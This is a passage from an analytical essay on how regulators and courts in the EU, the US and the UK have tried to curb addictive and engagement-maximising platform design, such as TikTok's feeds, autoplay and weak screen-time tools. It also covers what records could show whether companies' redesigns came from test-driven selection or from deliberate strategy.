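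The cookie consent law gave websites a new number to maximize, the share of visitors who accept, and selecting banners that raised it worked against the law's purpose. Regulators could still act against those designs. France's privacy regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google added a "reject all" button in 2022. A website's test results would show whether it chose a misleading banner because that banner got the most consent, and emails about the design might show whether anyone knew why it worked.

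### Rules about addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable and effective measures against them (Articles 34 and 35), as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* A platform therefore can't comply just by replacing a harmful feature with an equally harmful one that no law mentions.

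In February 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the app's screen-time tools seem ineffective because people can easily dismiss them. The Commission also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. In July it reached similar preliminary findings against Meta. It wants Instagram and Facebook to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make their recommendations less dependent on engagement (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

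A company that tests its safeguards for their effect on use would probably end up with ineffective ones. If one screen-time reminder cuts use by ten minutes a day and another by one minute, a company selecting for higher use will keep the second. Documents from an American lawsuit against TikTok, reported by NPR in October 2024, suggest a more deliberate choice. A tool that prompted teenagers after an hour had reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok didn't abandon it, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. The company had planned to judge the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. On this evidence, people knowingly chose a weak safeguard, which an A/B test alone could not have done.

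The Commission's latest findings go beyond individual features. On November 6, 2026, it accused TikTok of leading people into "rabbit holes" by showing those who watch videos about sadness or body image more and more of them. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and give more weight to what people explicitly ask for (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). A Commission official described the case as "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

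The ranking metric is a better target than autoplay, because changing it changes what the loop selects for. But that may not be enough. Suppose TikTok removed viewing time from its ranking model while its engineers kept testing new versions and launching whichever one people used longest. This would favour rankings built from likes, shares and other signals that predict viewing time. The outer loop of testing and launching would make the system optimise for viewing time again, even if no one put the metric back in the model. To prevent this, the Commission would also have to examine the measures that managers use to approve launches.

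TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can reply before the Commission decides. A fine could reach 6% of annual revenue. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality of the Commission's findings against Meta. None of these cases yet shows how a platform's feedback loop adapts to a final decision.

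### Verdicts against Meta and YouTube

American courts have moved faster. On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury that had heard Goodrow's testimony about YouTube's viewing target found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. A New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles award was $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

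A group of states had brought a larger case against Meta in federal court. Before the trial, the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion and Meta proposed $4 million, and the judge called both extreme (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). In August, during the trial, the judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), which was more than 4,000 times Meta's figure and about 1.2% of the states' figure.

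In these cases, the design of a feed counts as something a company does, much as it would for List. Jurors didn't have to decide whether a model had learned to manipulate the young woman, or whether viewers were part of the system that harmed her. The companies also didn't escape liability on the grounds that tests had selected many of the features.

An A/B test doesn't measure the cost of a lawsuit that arrives five years later. Damages therefore change what a loop selects for only if managers turn the expected cost into a rule, such as rejecting any launch that increases teenagers' use after midnight. An award of six million dollars is unlikely to persuade Google to do that, though thousands of similar awards might. The companies' appeals are strategy, while any redesign could result from both strategy and the loop's selection. Comparing launch rules from before and after the verdicts would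 show whether managers had changed what the tests reward or only paid the damages.

### A code that changed the defaults

The UK's children's code is one of the clearer cases of a rule that worked. Its 15 standards apply to online services that children are likely to use, and companies had to comply from September 2021. Under the code, companies should put children's interests first and make strong privacy settings the default. The code also discourages using children's data to keep them online, and its guidance mentions autoplay as an example.

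In the weeks before the deadline, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. TikTok stopped sending notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15, and after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for younger teenagers. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, later counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, more than in any other year.

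Wood had worked for the regulator that wrote the code, and the companies were also under pressure from American politicians and the EU, so the code may not account for all of the changes. Still, the timing and the close match between the code's standards and the new settings suggest that it had a real effect. Identifiable people made these changes, some of which applied worldwide, because they expected enforcement. Such foresight can help a company evade a rule, but it can also lead the company to comply early. The code holds the company responsible, whichever part of its software did the profiling.

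The code also restricted several engagement features at once. If TikTok's reading of the code was right, a team that lost autoplay for teenagers couldn't simply replace it with late-night notifications. But a count of design changes doesn't show how much time teenagers spent online afterwards. Teenagers could turn autoplay back on or give a false age, and engineers may have found other ways to raise use.

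YouTube could answer part of this question by using its own records to compare 17-year-olds, who got the new default, with 18-year-olds, who didn't. If the younger group's use fell at first and then caught up, the company could check whether teenagers had changed the setting themselves or new features had raised their use again. The comparison would work best for the first few months, because everyone in the younger group soon turned 18.

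### Records that could separate selection from strategy

An investigator could start with the features a company was considering before a ban and the gain each had shown in tests. In the invented example, a team that replaces autoplay with notifications, which gained four minutes in tests, is probably just following its tests. If the team instead builds the feature that gained 3.5 minutes, because lawyers expect legislators to ban notifications next, it is choosing the option that tested worse, which makes sense only as planning. A single choice could have other causes, such as a lack of engineers, so the investigator would need to look at many choices.

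The date of a redesign also helps show whether it came from selection or deliberate planning. Selection can act only after a rule has changed what the company can launch or how users behave, so a redesign that begins while a bill is still in committee must come from someone who knew about the bill.

Regulators can already demand some of these records. The RealPage settlement gives the Justice Department access to documents about changes in how the software is trained and sets prices. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require a platform to explain how it tests its recommender system. The Commission could ask for the results of every test of a screen-time tool, including the versions the company rejected. If the rejected versions reduced use more, the results would show that the company had selected a weak safeguard, even if nobody had recorded why.

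Evidence of strategy is harder to obtain because much of the planning goes through lawyers, whose advice is often confidential. Law360 reported that the judge who approved Meta's settlement raised concerns about how the company was handling claims of attorney–client privilege. An investigator who finds a full log of tests but no memos about the law shouldn't conclude that the loop adapted by itself, since the company may have been allowed to withhold the memos.
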